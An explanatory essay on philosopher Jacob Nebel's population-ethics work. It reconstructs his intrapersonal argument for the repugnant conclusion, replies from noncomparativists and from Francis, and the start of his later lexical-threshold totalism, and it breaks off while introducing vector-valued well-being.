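# Jacob Nebel on the repugnant conclusion: the intrapersonal addition paradox and totalism without repugnance

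## The repugnant conclusion and Nebel's argument for it

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Its best-known problem is whether a vast population of people with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller population of people with excellent lives. *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* (Nebel 2019) argues that it could, starting from claims about what is good for one possible person under risk. *Totalism without Repugnance* (Nebel 2022) develops a view on which the vast population need not be better, even for someone who thinks that more well-being is always better. The two works cannot both be accepted in full, because the later view violates a premise of the earlier argument. Nebel concedes this in a footnote to the later work and calls the premise "very hard to reject".

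Totalism says that one distribution of well-being is better than another if, and only if, it has the larger sum. Suppose we can measure how good lives are with numbers, and that an excellent life scores 100 and a life barely worth living (Nebel's shorthand is "mediocre") scores 2. Ten billion excellent lives then sum to one trillion. Any population of more than 500 billion mediocre lives has a larger sum, so totalists who accept these numbers must rank it higher. This is an instance of what the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, that for any number of excellent lives, some larger number of mediocre lives would be better. Parfit compared it to the way enough bottles with one drop of milk in each hold more milk than a few full bottles.

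Many philosophers reject totalism because it implies the repugnant conclusion, and Parfit (2016) was still trying to avoid the conclusion three decades after he named it. But rejecting totalism is not enough to avoid it, because premises that don't depend on utilitarianism also imply it.

### The mere addition paradox

The standard route is Parfit's mere addition paradox. Nebel's version compares three outcomes.

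| Outcome | 10 billion people | 9.99 trillion others | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | do not exist | 1 trillion | 100 |
| A+ | 111 | 1 | 11.1 trillion | 1.11 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 20 trillion | 2 |

A+ seems better than A. Everyone in A is better off in A+, and the only other difference is that A+ contains many additional people, far away, whose lives are worth living. Even if extra people don't make the world better, their presence should hardly cancel the gain to the original ten billion. Z seems better than A+ because it has the same people, with higher total and average wellbeing and perfect equality. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A, which is an instance of the repugnant conclusion.

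Philosophers have resisted both steps. Critical-level theorists hold that adding a life worth living makes the world worse if that life falls below a threshold set somewhat above zero. If the lives at level 1 fall below the threshold, A+ need not be better than A. Parfit rejected the move from A+ to Z by appealing to a view he called perfectionism, which holds that a change is for the worse if it involves losing one of the best things in life, whatever its net benefit. Nebel thinks the debate has reached something of a stalemate and builds an argument that uses neither step. He starts from what is good for a single person and never directly compares populations of different sizes, or populations in which some people fare better than others.

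### One possible person

A couple plan to conceive by injecting a single sperm into a single egg. Only one person could come from that pair of cells, and Nebel calls her Sally. If the couple go ahead as planned, Sally will certainly exist and will have a mediocre life, painless but drab, with a few simple pleasures. Her level of well-being will be *z*.

They have two other options. They could inject the sperm with a substance that will either give Sally a wonderful life, at level *a*, or prevent fertilisation, in which case she never exists. Their confidence that she will get the wonderful life is *p*. Or they could use a second substance, which guarantees that she exists. If the first substance would have given her the wonderful life, the second gives her a life at *a+*, considerably better than *a*. If the first would have prevented fertilisation, the second gives her a life at *z−*, which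 is worth living but considerably worse than *z*.

| Prospect | State 1 (probability *p*) | State 2 (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| A | *a* | Sally never exists |
| A+ | *a+* | *z−* |
| Z | *z* | *z* |

Each row is a prospect, an option that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Nebel asks which prospect is better for Sally, meaning which one a fully rational agent concerned only with her interests ought to prefer. The argument requires the levels to be ordered but not to have numerical values, so doubts about measuring well-being do not affect it.

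Nebel compares A+ with A using the Probable Addition Principle. According to this principle, a prospect is better for a person if she is better off in every state where she would have existed anyway and has a life worth living in every other state. Sally would have existed anyway only in state 1, where she is better off in A+. In state 2, she has a life worth living in A+ and does not exist in A. So A+ is better for her, whatever the value of *p*. Nebel regards the principle as the least plausible premise of the whole argument, and he ends up rejecting its obvious defence, which is that A+ leaves Sally better off in one state and no worse off in the other. But he argues that rejecting the principle means denying that a mediocre life is better for a person than never existing. Noncomparativists do deny this, because they hold that existing can be neither better nor worse for a person than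 never existing.

To compare Z with A+, Nebel relies on Minimal Prudence, which says that a guaranteed life at a mediocre level *z* is better for a person than a life at a somewhat worse level *z−* with a tiny enough chance *p* of an excellent life instead. The principle is weak because, however good the excellent life is, it only has to hold for some pair of mediocre levels and some probability, as small as one likes. In Nebel's example, *p* is one in a googolplex, and life at *z−* contains a fair amount of discomfort that life at *z* does not. Parents who chose A+ over Z would be accepting nearly certain discomfort for their child in exchange for a practically nonexistent chance of an excellent life.

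On the one-person counterpart of Parfit's perfectionism, a prospect is worse for someone if it lowers her chance of the best things in life, even when it brings her a great expected benefit. Sally's parents should then pick A+ however small *p* becomes. Nebel finds this absurd. In response to the original paradox, he thinks, we might be able to accept a theory of value that is neither egalitarian nor utilitarian, but we can't accept such a reckless theory of choice. Francis (2023), in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, agrees that we can't reject Minimal Prudence. This is awkward for Nebel's later view, lexical-threshold totalism, which does reject it.

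If *p* is small enough for Minimal Prudence to apply, Z is better for Sally than A+. A+ is better for her than A, so Z is also better for her than A. The same reasoning shows that, for any possible person, a guaranteed mediocre life is better than a small enough chance of an excellent life with nonexistence otherwise. Nebel calls this the intrapersonal repugnant conclusion.

Nebel points out that the name is a little misleading, because this claim does not seem repugnant. Most people would not think it monstrous for a couple to hope, for Sally's sake, that she would exist with a drab but pleasant life, and to pass up a one-in-a-googolplex chance of something wonderful. The claim is not obviously true, either. Someone who thinks that nobody can be worse off for never having existed will find it odd, since no outcome of Z would then be better for Sally than any outcome of A, and one outcome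 of A would be better for her than every outcome of Z. But this is a theoretical difficulty about comparing lives with nonexistence, and it lacks the force of the reaction to having trillions of people who live on muzak and potatoes instead of ten billion who flourish.

### From one person to many

The claim about Sally alone is not paradoxical, but Nebel's second stage shows that anyone who accepts the claim about single people has strong reason to accept the claim about populations. To keep the example small, suppose, unrealistically, that the relevant probability is one third. For each person, then, a life at *z* for certain is better than a one-in-three chance of a life at *a* with nonexistence otherwise. Compare a world containing only Ann, whose life is wonderful, with a world containing only Bob, Cat and Dan, whose lives are mediocre. Nebel uses three prospects over three equally likely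 states to argue that the second world must be better.

| Prospect | State 1 (1/3) | State 2 (1/3) | State 3 (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ann at *a* | Ann at *a* | Ann at *a* |
| A* | Bob at *a* | Cat at *a* | Dan at *a* |
| Z | Bob, Cat and Dan at *z* | Bob, Cat and Dan at *z* | Bob, Cat and Dan at *z* |

Every outcome of A and of A* contains one person at level *a*. By the Same-Number Equality Claim, two outcomes are equally good if they contain the same number of people and everyone in both is equally well off. It would be absurd to rank a world with Ann alone above a world with Bob alone when both lives go equally well, so the only real alternative to the claim is that the worlds are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Nebel replies that when two things are incommensurable, slightly improving one need not make it better than the other. But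 the world with Ann surely would be better if her life were slightly better than Bob's.

The next premise extends this equality from outcomes to prospects. Nebel calls a prospect egalitarian when everyone who exists in any of its outcomes is equally well off and every possible person in it has the same chances. By Stochastic Indifference for Equal Risk, two egalitarian prospects are equally good if all their possible outcomes are equally good. So A and A* are equally good. The restriction to egalitarian prospects avoids worries about fairness. Someone might still object that A gives the only chance of life to Ann while A* spreads it over three people, but that would count in favour of A*, and Nebel needs only that A* is at least as good as A.

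This stage relies mainly on Weak Pareto for Equal Risk, the principle that if one egalitarian prospect is better than another for each person who might exist, it is better overall. Bob, Cat and Dan each have a one-in-three chance of a wonderful life under A* and are certain to have a mediocre life under Z. By assumption, Z is better for each of them, so Z is better overall than A*.

Nebel defends the principle by induction on the number of possible people. If only one person might exist and a prospect is better for her, one ought to prefer it for her sake, and since there is nobody else to consider, one ought to prefer it from an impartial standpoint as well. Now suppose that the principle holds whenever *n* people might exist, and add one more possible person in a way that keeps the prospects perfectly equal. The prospect that is better for the other *n* is then better for her too. If it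 were not better overall, the reason would have to be some relation between her and the others. The most plausible candidate is inequality, but the prospects contain none. So the principle holds for *n* + 1 people, and hence for any number.

Some prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, would already object to the one-person case, because on their view a gamble can be good for a person and still be worse overall. Nebel's fallback is to limit the principle to cases in which the better prospect is free of risk, as Z is, and the argument still works with that limit.

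Relations other than inequality might also matter. Under A*, Bob, Cat and Dan each have a one-in-three chance of a wonderful life, but it is certain that one of them will have such a life. The gap between what each person can expect and what the world is sure to contain is much larger with a million possible people, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Philosophers who deny Weak Pareto appeal to this gap. Nebel does not call the induction decisive, and he even locates the feeling of repugnance at this step. Perhaps we value loving relationships, creative activity and sophisticated pleasures mainly as things for the world to contain, and only secondarily as good for the people who have them. That would explain why we will give up Sally's tiny chance of them for her sake but will not give up A*, which guarantees that they exist. Nebel is uncomfortable with this diagnosis because it seems perverse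 to care more about the contents of people's lives than about the people.

Z is better than A*, and A* is as good as A, so prospect Z is better than prospect A. Both prospects are riskless. By Certainty Equivalence, one riskless prospect is better than another if and only if its guaranteed outcome is better. The world of Bob, Cat and Dan is therefore better than the world of Ann. An associate editor of *Ethics*, the journal that published the article, denied that one can draw conclusions about outcomes from claims about prospects. Nebel answers that it would be repugnant enough to find prospect Z better than prospect A. Francis adds that even someone who rejected Certainty Equivalence, Stochastic Indifference and the Same-Number Equality Claim together would still have to rank Z above A*, which is about as bad. That seems right, so the two serious ways to resist the argument are to reject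 the Probable Addition Principle or Weak Pareto.

The toy numbers do no work. Take any number *k* of excellent lives and any probability *p* small enough for the intrapersonal repugnant conclusion to hold. Let *n* be a number of mediocre lives with

*n* ≥ *k*/*p*.

Let A guarantee the *k* excellent lives and Z the *n* mediocre ones, and let A* give every group of *k* people from among the *n* an equal chance of being the ones who exist, all at the excellent level. Each person's chance of existing in A* is then *k*/*n*, which is no greater than *p*. So Z is better than A* for each of the *n* people, and the four premises then imply that Z is better than A. With ten billion excellent lives and *p* at one in a million, *n* is 10^10 × 10^6 = 10^16, or ten quadrillion mediocre lives. A smaller *p* requires more people, but the number stays finite.

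The argument does not establish totalism. On the earlier scale, with excellent lives at 100 and mediocre ones at 2, a totalist needs just over fifty mediocre lives to outweigh each excellent one; the example above uses a million. Nebel's premises imply that some number is large enough, but do not settle whether a smaller one would suffice. They also do not cover populations in which some people are better off than others, so an egalitarian can accept all the premises. Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, notes that prioritarians who add up weighted well-being across a population also reach the repugnant conclusion.

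### Accepting the conclusion

Some philosophers see no paradox here. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, regards the repugnant conclusion as one of the few real theorems that ethics has produced. His main argument has the same structure as the mere addition paradox. He supports it with a principle of benevolence, which says that one world is better than another if every being who would exist in either would rationally prefer it out of self-interest. Huemer reasons that the badly-off people in A+ would rather have their lives than not exist, and that everyone else gains. Unlike Nebel, he takes the argument to favour totalism itself, since one can build a suitable A+ even when Z's total is only slightly greater than A's.

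Other arguments support the same conclusion. Ten minutes at well-being level 10 seem as good as five minutes at level 20, and it seems not to matter whether one person enjoys those minutes or two people share them. If so, a larger population can make up for a lower average. Huemer also asks why a great many slightly good lives should not add a great deal of value if each adds some. The usual examples of diminishing value, such as money, are things of which each extra unit adds less well-being, and that explanation cannot apply to well-being itself.

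Huemer tries to explain away the intuition against the repugnant conclusion. When people compare A with Z, they may be imagining which world they would like to live in. They cannot picture large numbers, and they are bad at compounding small ones. Most people guess that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles thick. They may also mistake a life that is barely good for one that is slightly bad. These are fair reasons for caution, though they don't all apply equally to Nebel's small example. The case of Ann, Bob, Cat and Dan is easy to imagine, but hard to judge because of the arbitrary assumption about one third.

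Torbjörn Tännsjö has defended the conclusion for longer. Huemer reports that Tännsjö (2002), in *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, tried to correct for the pull of self-interest by asking a different question, whether you would rather be certain of a life in Z or have a small probability of living in A and otherwise cease to exist. This is nearly the choice between Sally's prospects, except that ceasing to exist is a loss to someone who already exists, while never existing may not be a loss to anyone. In the 2020 article, Tännsjö suggests thinking of A as a last, happy generation that uses up the earth's resources, and of Z as millions of years of further generations living modestly, which makes A much less appealing.

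Tännsjö also suspects that ordinary lives may be barely worth living, in which case Z would look much like the world we know. Nebel has a good reply. If the lives of affluent Westerners are only just worth living, then a life just below that threshold is only slightly worse than theirs, and totalism seems to imply that enough such lives would be worse than billions of people being tortured from birth to death. So a higher threshold for a life worth living makes the repugnant conclusion easier to accept but makes this negative counterpart harder to accept.

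In 2021 Tännsjö and 28 other researchers, including Zuber and Venkatesh, published a short statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agree that a theory of population ethics may be adequate even if it entails the conclusion, and that avoiding it should no longer be the field's central goal. They explicitly neither endorse nor oppose the conclusion itself. Their reasons for the shared position differ and are partly incompatible. Some distrust the intuition, some doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning, and some think that populations as large as Z will never be a practical option.

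In the article, published in January 2019, Nebel is unwilling to accept the repugnant conclusion but uncomfortable with rejecting any premise, and so calls the argument "a paradox, rather than a proof". In the abstract of a talk at the London School of Economics, also titled *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, Nebel (2017) had promised to end with a "preferred solution", but the article offers none. Nebel finds the stage about populations far more compelling than the other stage, and suspects that the mistake, if there is one, lies in the argument's assumptions about Sally.

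## Whether a greater chance of existing can be better for a person

The Probable Addition Principle, which implies that A+ is better for Sally than A, is the weakest assumption about her. Anyone who rejects it has to explain why the mediocre life that A+ adds in state 2 doesn't help her, and why it might even cancel her gain in state 1.

Nebel narrows the possible explanations to two. Either a mediocre life is worse for Sally than never existing, or the two are not comparable. If a mediocre life were better for her, A+ would give her the better outcome in both states, and a prospect that is better for someone in every state must be better for her. If some mediocre life were exactly as good for her as never existing, a slightly better mediocre life would be better for her than never existing, and the same argument would apply to that life.

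The first option sets a personal critical level, a positive level below which existing is worse for a person than not existing. Nebel doubts that this is coherent, because it is unclear in what sense a life is worth living if it is worse for the person than nonexistence. A defender needs a zero point that does not depend on comparisons with nonexistence, and the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson have proposed one. As the length of good and bad lives approaches zero, their value approaches a single level, which counts as neutral. But if a woman's life is exactly at the positive critical level, cutting it to almost nothing would make her worse off, and then removing the last instant, so that she never exists, would be as good for her as her original life. Nebel finds this jump extremely unnatural, and it is hard to see what could explain it.

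### Noncomparativism

The second option is noncomparativism. Its most influential defence is one that Nebel takes from the philosopher John Broome and calls the metaphysical argument. If existing were better for Sally than never existing, then never existing would be worse for her. But if she had never existed, there would have been no Sally for that to be worse for. So existing is not better for her. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, compares the question to asking whether the number two is redder than the sun, since the number has no place on the scale of redness, not even at the bottom.

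Broome and Blackorby's group combine noncomparativism with a critical level, but their critical level measures what a life adds to the world, not whether the person would be better off not existing. On their view, a life can be good for the person who lives it and still make the world worse. Thomas calls this view strange but not inconsistent.

Noncomparativism also fits a common intuition. Suppose you have a frozen embryo that would grow into a happy child, Jill. You can incubate it, or toss a coin to decide whether to incubate it. Thomas, like many others, judges that the coin toss is exactly as good for Jill as incubating it for certain. It also seems to Thomas that a guaranteed life at level 6 would be worse for her than a coin toss between a life at level 10 and nonexistence. Someone who shares these reactions will doubt that A+ is better for Sally, since nearly all that A+ adds is a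 large chance of a mediocre life. Person-affecting views in ethics, which tie the importance of people's welfare to whether they already exist or would exist anyway, have a similar implication. According to Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, they typically imply that we are never required to make extra people more likely to exist, other things being equal.

Noncomparativists can't accept the rule that a prospect is better for someone if it is better in some state and worse in none. Nebel uses three equally likely states to show that the rule ranks prospects in a circle, each better than the next. So noncomparativists need not accept Probable Addition just because A+ is better for Sally in one state and, on their view, worse in neither.

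| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 10 | 5 | Sally never exists |
| L | Sally never exists | 10 | 5 |
| M | 5 | Sally never exists | 10 |

Sally exists under both K and L only in state 2, where L is better for her, so the rule ranks L above K. It ranks M above L because of state 3, and K above M because of state 1. These rankings form a cycle, which gives noncomparativists a good reason to give up the rule. They would then also lose the easiest defence of Probable Addition, which depends on it.

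As Nebel words it, Probable Addition contradicts noncomparativism. Suppose Sally certainly has a good life under one prospect and certainly never exists under another. Because she exists in no state under the second, the first trivially meets the principle's conditions, and the principle implies that it is better for her. Francis learned of this point from Kacper Kowalczyk and Michal Masny, whose manuscript *The Risky Existential Question and the Repugnant Conclusion* does not appear to have been published. Limiting the principle to cases in which the person has some chance of existing under both prospects easily fixes the problem, and Nebel's argument needs only this limited version.

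### Comparing chances

Noncomparativism is a claim about outcomes, but Sally's parents are choosing between prospects, so to block Nebel's argument, noncomparativists have to say how prospects compare for a person who might not exist.

Claims that one prospect is better for a person than another cannot be limited to cases where she is certain to exist under both. Suppose that a pregnancy is nearly complete and has a 99% chance of coming to term. One option would give the child a life at level 100, and the other a life at −100. The first is clearly better for the child, even though the child might never exist. Limiting comparisons to prospects with the same chance of existence does not work either. In one of Thomas's cases, a vitamin taken early in pregnancy would turn a mediocre life into a very happy one but would lower the chance of a birth from 95.01% to 95%. Thomas finds it obvious that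 the parents should take it for the child's sake.

Nebel's main counterexample goes after the metaphysical argument itself. The two states are equally likely.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 100 | Sally never exists |
| D | −100 | Sally never exists |
| D′ | Sally never exists | −100 |

C is better for Sally than D, because they differ only in state 1, where C gives her a wonderful life and D a terrible one. D′ gives her the same chances as D, with the states swapped, so it is just as bad for her. C is therefore better for her than D′. But there is no state in which she exists under both. Suppose the parents choose C. If state 1 obtains, Sally would not have existed under D′, so there would have been nobody for whom D′ was worse. If state 2 obtains, she doesn't exist, so there is nobody for whom C is better. The metaphysical argument, extended to prospects, thus implies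 that C is not better for her than D′, and Nebel concludes that the argument is unsound.

A reviewer objected that swapping states resembles swapping people, which some philosophers think can matter morally. Nebel replies that who gets a benefit may well matter, but that the state in which Sally gets it makes no similar difference to her. Thomas had constructed a similar case and noted that strict noncomparativists might refuse to rank the two prospects. They would then treat prospects as incomparable unless the person exists in exactly the same states under both. Thomas thinks such a theory would be of little use to population ethics even if it were true.

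Nebel does not say where the metaphysical argument goes wrong. One suggestion, from Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz, is that existing can be better for a person who exists, even though nonexistence would not have been worse for her if she had never existed. In *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction*, Arrhenius discusses what follows for population ethics if existence can be better or worse for someone than nonexistence.

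The case of C and D′ is convincing, but it is a weaker objection to noncomparativism about outcomes than to its extension to prospects. One could agree that C is better for Sally than D′ and still deny that any outcome in which she exists is better for her than one in which she does not. One would then need a rule for prospects that is consistent with both claims.

### The conditional-on-existence view

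One such rule ignores the states in which the person does not exist. On the conditional-on-existence view, a prospect is better for a person if it gives her higher expected well-being on the assumption that she exists:

conditional expectation = expected well-being ÷ probability of existing,

where states in which she does not exist add nothing to the expected well-being. C scores 100 and D′ scores −100, as they should. When a person has no chance of existing, the division is by zero and there is no score, so certain existence is neither better nor worse for her than certain nonexistence.

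This view also rejects Probable Addition. If the levels are those of the mere addition paradox (100 for *a*, 111 for *a+* and 1 for *z−*) and *p* is one in a thousand, prospect A scores 100 and prospect A+ scores (0.001 × 111) + (0.999 × 1) = 1.11, which is much worse. The score of 1.11 equals the average well-being of population A+ in the original paradox, because the view treats the states in which Sally exists the way average utilitarianism treats people.

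The economist John Harsanyi relied on this view to defend average utilitarianism over totalism. Harsanyi held that a just observer should choose as if behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing whose life they would have. In correspondence with Yew-Kwang Ng in 1977, he considered an observer who might not exist at all, and argued that it would be rational to maximise expected utility conditional on existing, since "only existing people can have real utility levels".

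The view shares some of average utilitarianism's problems. Suppose that one prospect gives Sally a 10% chance of a life at −100 and otherwise no life. Another gives her a 10% chance of a life at −110 and a 90% chance of a life at −98. The second has a conditional expectation of −99.2, so the view ranks it above the first, even though it guarantees her a miserable life and the first gives her a 90% chance of no life. Nebel considers this decisive against the view as stated, but not against a version restricted to prospects whose conditional expectation is not negative. The restriction would make sense if a miserable life were worse for a person than nonexistence but a good life were not better, which Nebel leaves open.

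His main objection applies even to the restricted version. There are two possible people, *i* and *j*, and four equally likely states.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Conditional expectation for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | *i* at 19 | *j* at 19 | *i* at 1 | *j* at 1 | 10 |
| B | *i* at 20 | *j* at 20 | *i* and *j* at 2 | *i* and *j* at 2 | 8 |

Under A, each person exists in two states, at levels 19 and 1, which average 10. Under B, each exists in three states, at levels 20, 2 and 2, which average 8. The conditional-on-existence view therefore ranks A above B for both people, and Weak Pareto for Equal Risk then implies that A is better overall. But in every state, everyone who exists under A would be better off under B. Combined with Nebel's premises about populations, the view also implies that of two equal populations at positive levels, the one at the higher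 level is better. So B has the better outcome in every state, even though the view and Weak Pareto for Equal Risk imply that A is the better prospect.

Defenders could insist on A because it is better for each person in expectation, but this is strange when they can be sure that the only person who will exist would have fared better under B. Or they could reject Weak Pareto, but then they had no need to reject Probable Addition, because the claim about Sally leads to the repugnant conclusion only with Weak Pareto. Harsanyi's defence of average utilitarianism has the same problem. Thomas calls the resulting theory veiled average utilitarianism. It ranks prospects by expected total well-being divided by expected population, which gives 10 ÷ 1 for A and 12 ÷ 1.5 for B. It avoids some absurd results of more familiar versions of average utilitarianism under risk, but Thomas regards this as more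 of a consolation than a defence.

### Nebel's argument for probable addition

So far, Nebel has argued only that the alternatives to Probable Addition are bad. He also argues directly for a slightly weaker principle, which requires at least a certain improvement in the states where the person would have existed anyway. The argument uses an intermediate prospect, A′, that carries some risk of a bad life. Here *d* is a gain in well-being, −*z* is the level of a life not worth living, and *y* is any positive level.

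| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | *a* | *a* | Sally never exists |
| A′ | *a* + *d* | −*z* | Sally never exists |
| A+ | *a* + *d* | *a* + *d* | *y* |

First, if we ignore state 3, A′ offers Sally a gain of *d* at some risk of a bad life. Unless we are extremely averse to risk, there must be some gain, some bad level and some probability of state 2 for which A′ is better for her than A. Second, including state 3 should not change this ranking, because she doesn't exist there under either prospect and the relative chances of states 1 and 2 stay the same. Third, if we ignore only state 1, A+ is better for her than A′, because A+ guarantees her a life worth living, while A′ gives her a bad life or none. Fourth, including state 1 should not change that ranking, because the two prospects give her the same life there. It follows that A+ is better for Sally than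 A, however likely state 3 is.

Francis objects to the fourth step, which depends on a sure-thing principle. Under this principle, we ignore any state in which two prospects have the same outcome. That may be a mistake when the prospects give a person different chances of existing in the other states. In Francis's example, the numbers are years of good life, and −1 stands for a slightly bad life.

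| State | Probability | Sally's life under A′ | Sally's life under A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 101 | 101 |
| 2 | 0.001% | −1 | 101 |
| 3 | 98.999% | she never exists | 1 |

If Sally exists under A′, she is about 99.9% likely to have 101 good years. Under A+ she certainly exists, but she is about 99% likely to have only one. Ignoring state 1 hides this difference, because it removes nearly all of the chance that her existence under A′ would be excellent. Given that she exists, she can expect about 100.9 good years under A′ and 2.0 under A+. If we counted nonexistence as zero, the figures would be about 1.0 and 2.0, so A+ would have the higher expectation. The fourth step is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that nonexistence has a level of wellbeing.

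Francis also shows that noncomparativists who accept the sure-thing principle must reject Probable Addition. The argument uses two equally likely states and two good levels of wellbeing, one higher than the other. Prospect P1 gives Sally the lower level in state 1 and no life in state 2. P2 gives her the higher level in state 1 and the lower in state 2, so by Probable Addition it is better for her than P1. P3 swaps the two outcomes of P2, so it is as good for her as P2 and therefore also better than P1. P1 and P3 both give her the lower level in state 1, so under the sure-thing principle only state 2 matters to their comparison. P3 is then better for her than P1 only if a guaranteed life at the higher level is better for her than certain nonexistence, which noncomparativists deny.

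If noncomparativists reject the sure-thing principle instead, they avoid that contradiction, and Nebel's positive argument loses its force. They have a reason to reject it. P1 is surely as good for Sally as itself, so if we ignore state 1, we have to say that nonexistence is as good for her as itself, which already gives nonexistence a value for her. Either way, noncomparativists have little reason to accept Probable Addition, so Nebel's argument can trouble them only if it doesn't need that premise.

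### The repugnant conclusion without probable addition

Francis replaces it with the Conditional Value Principle. A prospect is conditionally good for a person if she might exist and is sure to have a good life if she does, and conditionally bad if she might exist and is sure to have a bad life if she does. Under the principle, a conditionally good prospect is better for her than a conditionally bad one. The principle doesn't rank a greater chance of a good life above a smaller one. Nebel's comparison of C and D′ is an instance of the principle, so noncomparativists who accept his verdict on that case already accept part of it.

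Francis supports the principle by arguing that conditionally good prospects are good for a person, that conditionally bad ones are bad for her, and that what is good for her is better for her than what is bad for her. Noncomparativists can't explain why a prospect is good for her by saying that it is better for her than nonexistence. But Parfit thought that existing could be good for someone without being better for her than not existing, and Francis extends this idea to prospects.

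That position also has a controversial commitment. If a life can be good for Sally and nonexistence is not good for her, it seems natural to infer that the life is better for her. Strong Monotonicity is the general principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good. *The case for comparability*, by Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, uses this principle to argue against incomparability, and *In defense of value incomparability*, by Carlson and Risberg (2025), replies to those arguments. If the principle applies to what is good for a person, a noncomparativist who follows Parfit has to side with Carlson and Risberg. The Conditional Value Principle assumes less, because it only ranks good prospects above bad ones.

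It is first used to show that any population of good lives is better than any population of bad lives, whatever their sizes. To compare two good lives with three bad ones, suppose there are six possible people. In the first prospect, they are divided into three pairs. Exactly one pair will exist, with good lives, and each pair has a one-in-three chance of being that pair. In the second, they are divided into two trios. Exactly one trio will exist, with bad lives, and each trio has a one-in-two chance of being that trio. The first prospect is better for each of the six, so by Weak Pareto it is better overall. Since it guarantees two good lives and the second guarantees three bad ones, two good lives are better than three bad ones. Francis calls the general result the Absolute Value Principle.

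Francis has to strengthen two of Nebel's other premises to get from there to the repugnant conclusion. Minimal Prudence becomes Prudence, which also covers people who might not exist. It says that an improvement in some states is worth a loss in others if the loss is improbable enough by comparison, provided that the person exists in the same states either way. Stochastic Indifference for Equal Risk becomes Statewise Dominance for Equal Risk, which says that one egalitarian prospect is better than another if its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in some. Neither change seems to make the premises much less plausible.

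Suppose that we start with ten billion excellent lives, and that a probability of one in a thousand is low enough for Prudence. There are a million groups of ten billion possible people, and two sets of a million states each, with total probabilities of 99.9% for the first set and 0.1% for the second. In the table, *b* is the level of a slightly bad life, and "one group" means a different group in each state of a set.

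| Prospect | First set of states (99.9%) | Second set of states (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | the original group at *a* | the original group at *a* |
| R2 | one group at *a* | one group at *a* |
| R3 | one group at *a+* | one group at *b* |
| R4 | one group at *a+* | all groups at *z−* |
| R5 | one group at *b* | all groups at *z* |
| R6 | all groups at *z* | all groups at *z* |

R2 is as good as R1, because every outcome of both contains ten billion people at level *a*. R3 is better than R2 for each possible person, because it adds a small risk of a slightly bad life but offers a better life in the far likelier states. R3 is therefore better overall, by Weak Pareto. R4 replaces R3's bad lives with mediocre ones, so it is better by the Absolute Value Principle and Statewise Dominance. R5 is better than R4, again by Prudence and Weak Pareto, and R6 is better than R5 because it replaces bad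 lives with mediocre ones. So guaranteeing ten quadrillion mediocre lives (R6) is better than guaranteeing ten billion excellent ones (R1).

The step from R4 to R5 is the hardest to accept. Under R4, each person has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of an excellent life and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mediocre one. For her own sake, it makes sense to give up the first for an improvement in the second. But there is a 99.9% chance that the world will get ten billion slightly bad lives instead of ten billion excellent ones. Someone who rejects the repugnant conclusion will probably find that just as bad. Francis uses a similar gap between personal and overall chances in a separate argument against combining Weak Pareto with that rejection.

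One could avoid this by refusing to compare any prospects under which a person might not exist. Francis finds that position not very plausible, but not obviously wrong. It implies that C is no better for Sally than D′, and that the child in the nearly completed pregnancy has no stake in whether its life will be wonderful or terrible. Anyone who rejects that position but wants to stop at R4 must reject either Weak Pareto or Prudence.

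## Keeping the total view while rejecting the repugnant conclusion

*Totalism without Repugnance* sets out a theory on which Prudence and Minimal Prudence are both false. Nebel (2015) had already proposed a "lexical total utilitarianism" in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, an Oxford thesis supervised by Parfit. That was four years before the argument about Sally appeared in print, so Nebel did not devise the theory as an answer to it. Nebel wanted to keep the idea that more well-being is always better, while denying that any number of mediocre lives could contain more well-being than ten billion excellent ones.

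### McTaggart's oyster

The theory starts from a comparison that the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart made in 1927 between two possible lives. One lasts a million years and is excellent throughout in knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure. The other is the life of an oyster-like creature that is barely conscious, cannot love, and feels slightly more pleasure than pain. McTaggart thought the second life would be better if it went on for long enough, and he predicted that many people would find this conclusion repugnant. Nebel does, and he wants a single explanation of what is wrong with both this conclusion and Parfit's.

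The oyster-like creature neither gets bored nor remembers its past, so the second half of its life could be exactly like the first and should add just as much value. This counts against the suggestion that pleasure adds less and less value as it accumulates. Giving extra lives diminishing value would also violate separability, because the amount that a new life added would depend on how many people already lived on distant planets. We would have to count them before deciding what to do here.

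Nebel traces the repugnant conclusion to the habit of measuring well-being with single numbers. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that for any positive *x* and *y*, there is a whole number *n* such that *nx* is greater than *y*. If a year of the oyster's life is worth *x* and the whole excellent life is worth *y*, enough of those years must be worth more than the excellent life. By the same reasoning, enough mediocre lives must be worth more in total than any population of excellent lives, which is the repugnant conclusion. With negative numbers, the reasoning yields the negative repugnant conclusion, that for any number of horrible lives, some number of lives that are very nearly worth living would be worse.

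### Important and trivial goods

Nebel follows the economist Amartya Sen in treating well-being as a vector, or list of quantities. In the simplest version, the list has two entries, (*i*, *t*), where *i* measures important goods (perhaps friendship and knowledge) and *t* measures trivial ones (perhaps mild sensory pleasures). A mediocre life has *i* = 0 and a positive *t*, while an excellent life has a positive *i*. A horrible life has a negative *i*, and a life very nearly worth living has *i* = 0 and a slightly negative *t*. To find a population's total, we add up the important and trivial goods separately.

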